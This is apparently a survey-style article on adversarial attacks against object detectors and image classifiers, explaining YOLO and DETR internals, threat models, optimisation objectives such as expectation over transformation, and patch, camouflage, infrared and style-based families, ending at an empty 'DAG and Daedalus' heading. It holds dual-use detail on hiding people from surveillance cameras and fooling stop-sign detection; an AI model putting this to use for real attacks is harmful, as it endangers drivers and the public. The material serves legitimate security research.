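# Attacks on object detectors and image classifiers: patch, camouflage, infrared and style-based families

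## How detectors differ from classifiers, and how attacks on them are described

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In computer vision the input is an image, and most research concerns image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier assigns one label, or one set of label scores, to a whole image. An object detector outputs a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds in the image. Research on attacks began with classifiers, but a car or a surveillance camera mostly needs a detector, because its images are not cropped to a single object in advance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argue in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that an attack on a road-sign classifier is of no particular interest in itself, since no application has to label signs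 that already fill the picture.

Researchers often sort attacks on detectors into four families. A patch is a visible, bounded region, such as a printed square, whose pixels the attacker may choose freely. Camouflage is an adversarial texture that covers most or all of an object's surface to work from many angles. An infrared attack works through infrared radiation, against either a thermal camera or an ordinary one. A style-based attack uses a pattern that must look like a chosen style, material or natural picture. Most work in these families is aimed at physical attacks, in which the attacker changes the object, scene, light or camera before the image is captured. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the pixels afterwards.

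### One label against 845 boxes

A classifier outputs a single list of scores, one per class. For a photograph of a dog, the scores might be 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for wolf, and small fractions for everything else. The label is the class with the highest score, so an attacker who wants a wrong label only has to make one other class score higher than dog.

YOLOv2 is a good example of a detector, partly because several well-known physical attacks target it. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced it as a faster and more accurate version of YOLO ("you only look once"). The network reduces a 416 × 416 pixel input by a factor of 32 to a grid of 13 × 13 cells, and predicts five boxes at each cell. This gives 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes per image, however many objects the image contains.

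Each candidate starts from an anchor box, which *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes as a box of predefined shape that matches a typical object shape. The network then adjusts the anchor, a step known as box regression. For a cell that lies $c_x$ columns from the left edge and an anchor of width $p_w$, the raw outputs $t_x$ and $t_w$ give the box's horizontal centre and width:

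$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x, \qquad b_w = p_w e^{t_w}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the centre of the box cannot leave its cell. A candidate in the seventh column ($c_x = 6$) with $\sigma(t_x) = 0.5$ has its centre 6.5 cells from the left, which is pixel 208, the middle of the image. If $t_w$ is 0, the box has the same width as the anchor, and if $t_w$ is 0.69, the box is about twice as wide as the anchor. The vertical position and height follow the same rules.

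A fifth number is the objectness score, roughly the model's confidence that the box contains an object of any kind. Redmon and Farhadi trained it to predict the probability of an object multiplied by the box's intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The remaining numbers are class scores, which give the probability of each class assuming the box contains an object. For the 80 classes of COCO, a standard dataset of labelled photographs, each candidate box has 85 numbers and the whole output has 71,825, while a classifier for the same classes would output 80.

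Two steps reduce these numbers to a handful of boxes. The first multiplies each candidate's objectness by its best class score and drops the candidate if the product falls below a threshold. A box with objectness 0.8 and a "person" score of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.72 and is probably kept, while one with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.08 and is probably dropped. The threshold is a setting that varies a lot. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reports a threshold of 0.1 for its YOLOv2 experiments and a default of 0.8 for the version of Faster R-CNN, another detector, that it also tested. Even on the same model, an object is easier to hide at a threshold of 0.8 than at 0.1.

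The second step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates. The detector usually produces several neighbouring candidates for the same object. Standard NMS keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining candidates.

NMS makes it harder to hide an object. Suppose twelve candidates cover a person and clear the threshold, the best with confidence 0.85 and the next with 0.80. NMS keeps the best and deletes the other eleven. If an attack pushes only the best below the threshold, NMS keeps the second instead, and the person is still in the output. A hiding attack therefore has to push every candidate that covers the object below the threshold. Those candidates also change as the object moves into other grid cells. Eykholt and colleagues list this among their reasons for calling detectors harder to attack than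 classifiers, along with the fact that an object's size and position in the scene can vary.

The number of candidates depends on the model and the input size. Eykholt and colleagues used a 19 by 19 grid, which gives 1,805 candidates. YOLOv3, the next version, uses three grids of different resolutions with three boxes per cell, for a total of 10,647, a number that appears in the full title of *YOLO* (2022).

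### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD, both common targets, produce boxes and labels together in a single pass through the network. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs a region proposal network, which picks out areas likely to contain an object, and then labels and refines each area. Some attacks corrupt the proposal step, which one-stage detectors lack. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared four digital attacks and found that three depended on this step and so could not directly attack YOLO or SSD.

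Some evidence suggests that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experimental result to that effect and connects it to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given prediction. This field is larger in one-stage detectors. A cell in YOLO uses features from much of the image, as Lu and colleagues also noted, so pixels outside a box can affect the prediction inside it.

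A third design has neither anchors nor NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector built on the transformer, an architecture in which every part of the input can exchange information with every other part. DETR has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, far more than there are objects in a typical image. Each slot outputs either one box with a label or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairs that minimise the total error in labels and box positions, and the loss pushes all the other slots towards "no object". The loss therefore penalises duplicates, such as two slots detecting the same dog, so the model learns to avoid them and doesn't need a separate step to delete them.

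A hiding attack on DETR must make the slot that detects the object predict "no object" without another slot detecting it instead. Only tests on the model can show whether this is easier than suppressing a cluster of YOLO boxes.

Some newer versions of YOLO have also dropped NMS. The comparison of versions in *YOLO26* (2026) lists both YOLOv10, from 2024, and the YOLO26 model as free of NMS. An earlier paper, *YOLO26* (2025), presents the model as the first YOLO release to drop the step, which conflicts with the listing of YOLOv10. It also notes that YOLOv13 still depended on NMS. Results on YOLOv2 from 2018 or 2019 therefore concern a pipeline that some current detectors no longer use.

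### What an attacker wants, knows and may change

Attacks on detectors can have four outcomes:

- A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there. Some papers say vanishing or disappearing.
- An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Other names are fabrication and creating.
- A mislabelling attack leaves the object detected but gives it a wrong label.
- A latency attack slows the detector down, which matters where a system has to react in real time.

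Attacks change different parts of the detector's output depending on the result they seek. Chow and colleagues lower objectness across the image to hide objects and raise it to produce false ones. To cause mislabelling, they change the class scores and try to keep the boxes in place. In their appearing attack, Eykholt and colleagues first raise one box's objectness above 0.2, and only then raise the score of the class they want the detector to report. Nguyen and colleagues describe a latency attack that fills the image with false boxes, so that NMS has too many overlaps to process. This attack should not work on DETR or the NMS-free versions of YOLO, which have no NMS step to overload.

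The outcome is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Knowledge is divided into three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients and can at most see the model's outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

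An attacker without access to gradients has two main options. One is to send the model many slightly different images and watch how the boxes and scores change. The other is to design the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a different model. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version with several surrogates, where the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the losses on all of them, in the expectation that a pattern that works on several known detectors is more likely to work on an unknown one.

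An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge of the model. A digital attack assumes that the attacker can change the image file or the data stream behind the camera. Eykholt and colleagues argue that for a car this amounts to controlling the vehicle's input system, and that it is more realistic to assume the attacker can reach only the surroundings, such as signs, walls or clothing. An attacker may have full knowledge of a public model but no access to the camera. Many experiments with printed attacks assume this combination of white-box knowledge and physical access.

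Digital attacks usually limit how far the altered image can be from the original, using one of three measures of distance. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_0$ counts how many pixels have changed. For example, an $L_\infty$ limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 allows every pixel to change, but not by enough for most people to notice. A patch attack instead can give the pixels inside the patch any value but leaves those outside unchanged.

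### The objective, on screen and in print

Nearly all of these attacks are optimisation problems. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its errors are small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image until the errors are large. Nguyen and colleagues write the general form as

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{adv}(x + \delta, y; \Theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x + \delta, x) < \epsilon$$

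where $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the change to it, $\Theta$ the model's fixed weights and $y$ the output that the attack refers to, either the truth or what the attacker wants in its place. The distance $d$ and the bound $\epsilon$ are the limit on the change. The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ is small when the attack works, and it is where the attacker's goal enters. For hiding a stop sign, Eykholt and colleagues use

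$$L_{adv} = \max_{s,\,b} P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

the highest "stop sign" probability in any box $b$ of any grid cell $s$. Once the highest is below the detection threshold, all of them are. Each step of the optimisation works mainly on whichever box is strongest at the time, and when that one drops the next comes under pressure. This deals with the problem that NMS poses.

A solution to this problem often fails when printed. The camera captures the print from a different angle and distance and in different light, and adds its own noise, so the fine pattern that changed the scores is lost. In 2017, Lu and colleagues thought detectors might be safe for a related reason. Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the same pattern reaches the labelling stage at slightly different positions and sizes, and it would have to work in all of them. They found no evidence that such a pattern existed,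 but added that this did not make detectors immune.

The usual way to make an adversarial pattern work under changing conditions is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) proposed for classifiers. The attacker picks a range $T$ of transformations the pattern is likely to undergo, such as rotation, scaling, brightness changes and camera noise, and minimises the average loss over that range instead of the loss on one image. Because the attacker can't compute this average exactly, the program samples a few random transformations at each step and follows the gradient through them, so every transformation must be differentiable. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues treat the 3D rendering of a textured model as one more transformation, which lets them optimise a texture for many viewpoints at once.

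Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the pattern, which makes it easier for a person to see. The method also depends on how well $T$ matches the transformations that occur in practice. Eykholt and colleagues found that their first patterns failed when the sign moved from its original place in the image, which is consistent with the 2017 argument by Lu and colleagues. When they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation, the signs fooled YOLOv2 in most frames of their test videos. Lu and colleagues had therefore identified a real obstacle but overestimated how hard it would be to overcome.

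Printing adds two further terms. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, combined them with a loss for hiding people. With the averaging over images $x$ and transformations $t$ written out, the objective for a patch $p$ is

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[L_{adv}(A(x, p, t); \Theta)\big] + \alpha L_{nps}(p) + \beta L_{tv}(p)$$

where $A(x, p, t)$ is the image $x$ with the transformed patch pasted onto the person, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the experimenters choose by trial. There is no $\epsilon$ here, because the patch's outline is the limit.

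The non-printability score, which Thys and colleagues took from earlier work on eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, keeps the patch to colours that a printer can produce:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{i} \min_{c \in C} |p_i - c|$$

The score adds up the distance from each pixel $p_i$ to the nearest colour in a printable set $C$. If the printable greys were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.6 would add 0.1 to the score and a pixel of 0.5 would add nothing. Without this term, the optimisation could rely on colours that the printer would replace with others.

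Total variation penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{i} \sqrt{h_i^2 + v_i^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the difference in value between pixel $p_i$ and its right-hand neighbour, and $v_i$ is the difference between $p_i$ and the pixel below it. A patch of one flat colour scores 0 and a fine checkerboard scores very high. Smoothness matters mostly because it helps a pattern work from a distance. Eykholt and colleagues first used an ordinary norm, which produced heavily pixelated patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away. When they used total variation instead, the patterns worked from further off. Neither term makes a pattern inconspicuous, so a smooth, printable patch can still be garish.

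### How researchers score an attack

Two basic scores for a detector are precision, the share of its reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects it finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold and on how much a box must overlap the true one to count as correct, which is commonly an IoU of at least 0.5.

Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. It ranks all the boxes for one class by confidence, tracks precision as recall rises down the list, and averages the precision over evenly spaced levels of recall. In the common interpolated version, the value at each level is the best precision at that recall or any higher one. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes and often over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 as well, and papers do not always use the term in the same way. The choice of IoU thresholds can change the score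 substantially. Redmon and Farhadi report 44.0 for YOLOv2 on COCO at an IoU of 0.5 and 21.6 over the full range.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. It can diverge completely from AP. Suppose a detector is run on 100 images with one person in each. It finds all 100 people, each with confidence 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 with the true box, and produces no false boxes. An operator raises an alarm for any person detected with confidence above 0.5.

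| Invented case | Recall at confidence 0.5 | Hiding success rate | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | – | 100 | 70 |
| 80 people drop from confidence 0.9 to 0.3 | 20% | 80% | 100 | 70 |
| 300 false "person" boxes appear at confidence 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 25 | 17.5 |
| Every box slips from IoU 0.8 to 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 100 | 30 |

The attack in the second row suppresses four in five alarms but leaves AP unchanged, because AP depends only on the ranking and no false box ranks above the real ones. Real detectors produce false boxes, so in practice AP would usually fall somewhat. The false boxes in the third row sharply lower AP, although the attack hides nobody. A paper that reported only AP at 0.5 would show no effect for the attack in the last row.

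Averaging over classes can also hide an attack's effect. If a detector has an average precision of 50 on each of 80 classes and an attack reduces "person" to 0 without affecting the others, mAP falls only from 50 to 49.4.

Success rates are hard to compare because papers define both the trial and the effect differently. For hiding attacks, Chow and colleagues count the objects detected in the clean image that no box of any label covers after the attack. Eykholt and colleagues count the video frames in which the detector reports no stop sign. If a detector boxes the sign correctly but labels it "clock", the attack succeeds by Eykholt's definition and fails by Chow's. For appearing attacks, Chow and colleagues count images rather than objects, and one extra box anywhere makes the image a success. Success rates for attacks on classifiers also need a stated aim. Athalye and colleagues took 100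 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. The model classified 82 as "rifle" and another 16 as something else that was not a turtle, so the success rate is 82% if the aim is "rifle" and 98% if the aim is any label other than turtle.

It also helps to compare an attack's effect with that of an ordinary object in the same place. A patch of random noise can prevent a few detections just by covering part of a person, so Thys and colleagues tested one as a control.

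In video, it matters which frames an attack succeeds in, as well as how many. Suppose that a detector misses a stop sign in 70 of 100 frames as a car approaches. The attack's success rate is 70% whether the 30 detections all come at the start, giving the car early warning of the sign, or in the last metres, when it may be too late to brake. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real vehicle to act on the majority of recent predictions rather than on a few frames, but they tested only the detector, without the control system that would make that decision.

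## How surveys sort the attacks

Researchers have no agreed way of classifying attacks on computer vision. Each survey groups them according to what its reviewers wanted to compare, so the same attack can have a different label in each one.

### By attacker and by part of the detector

Nguyen and colleagues describe each attack on a detector by eleven attributes. Four concern the attacker: whether the attack is digital or physical, how much the attacker knows, what outcome the attacker wants, and whether that outcome includes a specific label. The other seven concern the method, such as the type of detector, the limit on the size of the change, and whether the attacker needs a new pattern for every image or can reuse one.

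One of the seven is the component under attack, the part of the detector that the pattern disrupts. Most of the 23 attacks in the survey target the class scores, and others target objectness, box positions or region proposals. A few target less obvious parts. Because detectors use context, one attack changes the labels of objects that usually appear near the target as well as the target's own label. Another targets the relevance map, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to a detection. Its designers noticed that these maps are similar across detectors, so an attack on them may transfer better.

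Knowing which component an attack targets helps predict which detectors it can affect. Daedalus shrinks false boxes and reduces their overlap so that NMS deletes fewer of them. Like a latency attack, it should fail on DETR because DETR doesn't use NMS.

The scheme suits digital attacks best. Only three of the 23 attacks have a physical version, and all three are patches. The attribute for how much of the image changes has two values, "patch" and "entire image". No attribute distinguishes a painted car from a printed square, or a thermal camera from an ordinary one.

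### By what carries the pattern

Surveys of physical attacks pay more attention to the thing the attacker makes. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, call it the adversarial medium and list ten kinds: stickers, patches, clothing, whole images, light, cameras, eyeglasses, 3D-printed objects, makeup and bulbs. They rate each medium for effectiveness, stealth and robustness, which they consider hard to achieve together. Clothing rates well on all three. Bulbs, which show up as bright spots on a thermal camera, rate lowest for stealth. But the ratings for four of the ten media, including bulbs, are each based on a single attack, so they reflect one experiment more than the medium in general.

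Some attacks fit more than one medium. Stickers differ from patches mainly in having irregular shapes that can follow a curved surface, whereas patches are usually regular. Wei, Tang and colleagues count translucent stickers on a camera lens as stickers, although they have a separate medium for attacks that modify the camera.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks into three broader forms: patches placed on part of an object, camouflage textures wrapped around it, and optical attacks that use light. It also separates invasive attacks, in which the attacker must modify the target object, from non-invasive ones, such as shining a laser at it. The distinction matters in practice because someone who puts stickers on a road sign needs time beside it and leaves evidence behind, while someone using a projector can switch it off.

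The same survey records whether the object or the camera moved during the physical test. Of the 38 attacks on image recognition it lists, 36 were tested in a static setting and two in a dynamic one. A static test might be enough for a checkout machine that photographs goods on a counter, but it is weak evidence of how an attack would work on a camera in a moving car.

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey since extended to cover work up to 2025, classifies attacks by task, physical form and method. The tasks include face recognition, driving, surveillance and remote sensing. The methods include a hybrid in which the attacker queries the target many times to build a surrogate, then designs the physical attack on the surrogate. Complete physical demonstrations of this hybrid are rare.

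Wei, Pu and colleagues sort attacks by physical form into patches, optical attacks and 3D-printed objects. They divide patches into meaningful ones, which people can recognise as a real object, and meaningless ones. They use "patch" broadly enough to cover all seven attacks on vehicle detectors in their table, including one named "full-coverage camouflage". This broad usage affects any count of the field, and it makes it easier to justify their claim that patches are the most common approach in physical attacks. They also note that most defences concentrate on patches, but a defence that searches for a small, suspicious region might be useless against a car covered in a pattern.

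*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) also sorts attacks by the task they target and the form they take in the real world. It covers 94 attacks on tasks ranging from traffic-sign recognition to depth estimation.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, instead follow an attack through the process of making and photographing it. They write the image that reaches the model as

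$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the pattern as designed on a computer. Manufacturing, $M$, turns the pattern into an object or a beam of light. Re-sampling, $R$, is the step in which a camera captures the result under conditions $c$, such as the weather and the viewing angle. A digital attack skips both steps and adds $\delta$ directly.

Suppose the design calls for a red of brightness 0.9, the printer reaches only 0.8, and the camera records 0.4 at dusk. Brightness falls by 0.1 in manufacturing and 0.4 in re-sampling, so a better printer would do little to help the attack. Expectation over transformation mostly addresses re-sampling losses, while the non-printability score addresses manufacturing losses.

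Wang, Liu and colleagues then divide manufacturing into touchable attacks, such as printed clothing, and untouchable ones, which use light. They divide re-sampling according to whether the environment or the camera distorts the pattern. Some attacks appear under both manufacturing and re-sampling. For example, they list one that uses flickering LED light both as an untouchable attack and among those designed to survive changes in the environment.

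A survey can also sort attacks by how they are deployed. An attacker can place a flat printed object, cover a solid object with a 3D texture, or send a signal such as light or sound. How well an attack transfers and how easily people notice it are separate questions, and both are matters of degree. A pattern may transfer only between networks of the same design, or from a convolutional network such as YOLO to a transformer such as DETR, or even from an ordinary camera to a thermal one. People may notice it at once, mistake it for something natural, or be unable to see it.

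### Shared terms with different meanings

Surveys also use the same terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues classify the person-hiding patch by Thys and colleagues as targeted, because they treat "no object" as the target. Wang, Yao and colleagues classify it as untargeted, presumably because the attacker doesn't want any particular wrong label. In their table, Nguyen and colleagues also list the patch as image-specific. This looks like a mistake, since Thys and colleagues optimised a single patch over many images, which fits the survey's own definition of a universal attack.

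"Grey-box" is even less consistent:

- Nguyen and colleagues use it for any incomplete knowledge of the model.
- For Wei, Tang and colleagues, the attacker knows the model's structure and can query it but doesn't have its parameters.
- Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer attacks, even between models with very different architectures. Most of the other surveys would call these black-box.
- Wei, Pu and colleagues extend it to attackers who can interfere with the training process or the sensors.

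The same attack can also be labelled both "white-box" and "black-box". Wang, Yao and colleagues list a printed "invisibility cloak" from 2020 as white-box, while Wei, Pu and colleagues list it as black-box. Both labels make sense because its designers optimised the pattern on detectors they could inspect and then tried it on others. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving such attacks several labels. They add "grey-box" if a white-box attack still works on a model with a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) or different training data, and "black-box" if it works on a different detection algorithm. Anyone comparing attacks from these tables should therefore check in the original papers which model the researchers used to design the pattern and which one they attacked.

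### Four families on different axes

None of the schemes above sorts attacks into patch, camouflage, infrared and style-based families. All four names are common in the literature, but they describe different properties. Patch refers to the extent of the change, camouflage to how much of the object it covers, infrared to the part of the spectrum, and style-based to a constraint on appearance. Patch and camouflage are nearly mutually exclusive, since a pattern that covers most of a car is hardly a bounded region on it. Infrared and style-based attacks can use either a patch or camouflage.

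Three two-way choices roughly describe an attack: whether it covers a bounded region or most of the surface, whether it works in visible light or infrared, and whether its pattern is unconstrained or must look like something. This gives eight combinations, so the four family names can't distinguish them all.

The table below shows five attacks on detectors: the patch by Thys and colleagues, a "naturalistic" clothing patch made with a model that generates realistic pictures, a vehicle camouflage called CAMOU, clothing made of thermal insulation, and a board of small bulbs that confuses thermal cameras. The labels by form come from Wei, Pu and colleagues, and the labels by medium come from Wei, Tang and colleagues.

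| Attack | Extent | Spectrum | Required look | Label by form | Label by medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hiding patch | Bounded region | Visible | None | Meaningless patch | Patch |
| Naturalistic patch | Bounded region | Visible | Natural picture | Meaningful patch | Clothing |
| CAMOU | Most of the surface | Visible | None | Meaningless patch | Sticker |
| Insulating clothing | Most of the surface | Infrared | None | Meaningless patch | Clothing |
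| Board of bulbs | Bounded region | Infrared | None | Adversarial light | Bulb |

The naturalistic patch belongs to both the patch and the style-based families, and the insulating clothing is both infrared and camouflage. An infrared patch, a bounded piece of material that disrupts a thermal image, belongs to both the infrared and the patch families. If a patch must be "visible", it qualifies only if that means visible to the camera, because a person may see nothing unusual. Wei, Pu and colleagues also describe a cross-modal patch meant to work against ordinary and thermal cameras at once, so the infrared label describes only part of its purpose.

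The infrared family also includes different kinds of attack. Insulating clothing changes the heat pattern that reaches a thermal camera, while an infrared laser aimed at a road sign adds light that people can't see but an ordinary camera records. Wei, Pu and colleagues group the clothing with patches and the laser with adversarial lights. Wang, Liu and colleagues split attacks on thermal cameras in a similar way, classing warming and cooling pastes as touchable and bulbs as untouchable.

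### Where AdvCam belongs

AdvCam, an attack on image classifiers that Duan and colleagues published in 2020, can be labelled as either camouflage or style-based. The paper's title describes it as adversarial camouflage, but its method is based on style transfer, which gives one image the look of another. The attack disguises the adversarial pattern as something natural, such as rust on a stop sign.

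Wei, Pu and colleagues list AdvCam as a meaningful patch, although they caption their picture of it "Adversarial Camouflage". Wei, Tang and colleagues put it under "image", the medium in which the change spreads over the whole picture. Wang, Yao and colleagues label it "pixel-wise" in their table, which is not one of the three forms they define. Nguyen and colleagues' scheme excludes AdvCam because the scheme covers only attacks on detectors. In a scheme based on deployment, AdvCam's rusty-looking printed sign would seem to be a flat object, but AdvCam could also count as 3D camouflage if that class includes textures made without 3D rendering.

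AdvCam fits best in the style-based family. It is not strictly a patch, because the attacker can't choose the pixels freely and also keep the look of rust. It is also not camouflage in the sense of a texture that works from many angles around an object, since a road sign is flat and Wang, Yao and colleagues record only a static test. In the title, "camouflage" means disguise in the everyday sense.

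These surveys agree much more on the rest of the threat model. Wei, Pu and colleagues describe AdvCam as a white-box attack on traffic-sign recognition, as do Wang, Yao and colleagues. Wei, Tang and colleagues list its task as classification. The task and the attacker's knowledge are therefore a safer basis for comparing AdvCam with other attacks than the name given to its form.

### Attacks outside the four families

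Many attacks fit none of the four families, and the largest group of these uses visible light. Researchers have projected patterns onto stop signs, aimed laser pointers at objects, and reflected light onto road signs with mirrors. One team used only triangular shadows, adjusting the corners until the classifier failed, and Wei, Pu and colleagues give the attack's success rate as 95%. Like infrared laser attacks, these attacks change the light on an object without touching it. But the four-family scheme includes a laser attack on a sign only if the beam is infrared.

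Attacks on the camera are missing as well. Wei, Pu and colleagues describe translucent stickers on a lens that made a Tesla driver-assistance system misclassify red traffic lights as green. Sound can also interfere with a camera by disturbing the motion sensor that steadies its image. The camera then corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. The TPatch attack combines this with a printed patch that stays harmless until the blur activates it, so an inspector who tested the patch without the sound would find nothing wrong. TPatch belongs to the patch family, but that label leaves out the trigger.

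Other attacks change an object's shape. For example, 3D-printed objects placed on a car's roof make the car harder to detect with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. One attack on face recognition uses ordinary cartoon stickers and optimises only their position and rotation. This isn't quite a patch attack either, because the attacker doesn't design the pattern.

Finally, the families don't cover digital changes to the whole image, which make up 15 of the 23 detector attacks listed by Nguyen and colleagues. These attacks show how a detector behaves when printing and camera noise don't weaken the attack.

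### The case for keeping the families

The families overlap and omit some attacks, so they aren't a complete classification. Their names also don't indicate the attacker's goal or knowledge of the model. For example, a patch may hide a person or create a false object, and its designer may or may not have had the model's weights.

Still, studies within a family tend to share methods, and therefore weaknesses. Vehicle camouflage has to work from many directions, and repainting real cars for every test is expensive and can be dangerous, so most studies use simulators or toy cars. Style-based attacks need to be tested on people as well as models. Wei, Pu and colleagues mention PAN, a dataset of human ratings and eye-tracking data for 2,688 images, which measures how natural physical attacks look in driving scenes. Such ratings matter much less for a pattern that only a thermal camera can record.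 The type of sensor is more important for infrared attacks, because results from a thermal camera may not apply to an ordinary one.

Sorting by medium or by stage also produces overlaps, as the lens stickers and the LED attack show. A long list of attributes avoids most overlaps but hardly groups the attacks. Even without the component under attack and the size limit, the nine other attributes that Nguyen and colleagues use allow 5,760 combinations for 23 attacks. Many of those combinations make no sense, but few attacks would still share a class.

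The families work reasonably well as overlapping labels, as long as reviewers record the attacker's goal, knowledge and access separately. Reviewers can then compare an infrared patch with insulating clothing to see which cameras each defeats, and with a printed patch to see how far away each still works.

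## Digital changes to the whole image

Attacks that change every pixel digitally avoid the losses caused by printing and photography, so they give a useful baseline for physical attacks. Chow and colleagues' TOG (Targeted Objectness Gradient) is a good main example because it uses the same procedure to hide objects, make false ones appear and cause mislabelling.

### How TOG selects its goal

A detector's training loss has three parts. The objectness loss penalises wrong objectness scores, the box loss penalises errors in position and size, and the class loss penalises wrong labels. TOG computes how each pixel affects these losses. The attacker sets the goal by choosing which parts of the loss to use and what output to treat as correct:

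- For hiding, the attacker declares that the correct output is an empty list of objects and minimises the objectness loss. This loss is small only if every candidate box has low objectness.
- For appearing, the attacker keeps the empty list but maximises the objectness loss, so even candidates over bare road or sky gain objectness.
- For mislabelling, the attacker copies the detector's output on the clean image, replaces "stop sign" with, say, "umbrella", and minimises all three parts. The class loss pulls the labels towards the new ones while the other two hold the boxes in place.

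TOG also has an untargeted version, which maximises all three parts relative to the original output and accepts whatever errors result.

When the attacker is minimising a loss $L^*$, each round updates the image $x'_t$ as follows:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big[\,x'_t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_t} L^*)\,\big]$$

The detector processes the current image, and the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step $\alpha$. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. To maximise a loss, the attacker replaces the minus sign with a plus.

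Chow and colleagues ran TOG for ten rounds with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Suppose the step is 2 levels and a pixel starts at 120. If its gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter value, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The sign function ignores the size of the gradient, so pixels that hardly matter change as much as important ones, and the untargeted version changed 97% to 99% of all pixels.

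On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 83.4 on unaltered images. Hiding reduced it to 0.32, appearing to 0.25, and mislabelling to about 3. These scores are similar, but the number of boxes fell sharply under hiding, rose sharply under appearing and hardly changed under mislabelling. Mislabelling was the least precise of the three. When the target was the label the detector had considered least likely, almost every object lost its correct label, but fewer than 80% took the target label.

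### The same procedure on a classifier

The update is the same for an image classifier, but the loss has only one part, the label error. The attacker can minimise the error for a chosen wrong label or maximise it for the true one. Attacks that hide objects or make false ones appear have no direct equivalent, because an ordinary classifier always gives some label.

Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent (PGD). It also works on detectors, but with a different loss from the one used against classifiers, so Chow and colleagues are only partly right when they argue that attacks designed for classifiers are not applicable to detectors. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) applied PGD to the class loss of the detector SSD, which reduced its mAP on PASCAL VOC from 78.7 to 1.8.

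Image size is a bigger practical difference. Many classifiers accept only one input size, while the operator of a YOLOv3 detector can choose among several. Chow and colleagues computed a TOG pattern at 416 × 416 pixels. It reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 0.56% at that size, but only to 25.3% when they shrank the image to 352 × 352 and to 12.2% when they enlarged it to 480 × 480. Shrinking weakened the attack more because it loses more of the fine detail that the attack depends on.

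TOG requires white-box knowledge and access to the image after capture. It is also too slow to compute a new pattern for every frame of live video. On the graphics card that Chow and colleagues used, attacking one image and running YOLOv3 on it took about a second, against 0.03 seconds for detection alone. TOG therefore has a universal version for hiding and appearing attacks, in which the attacker computes a pattern once on a training set and then adds it to any image.

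### DAG and Daedalus

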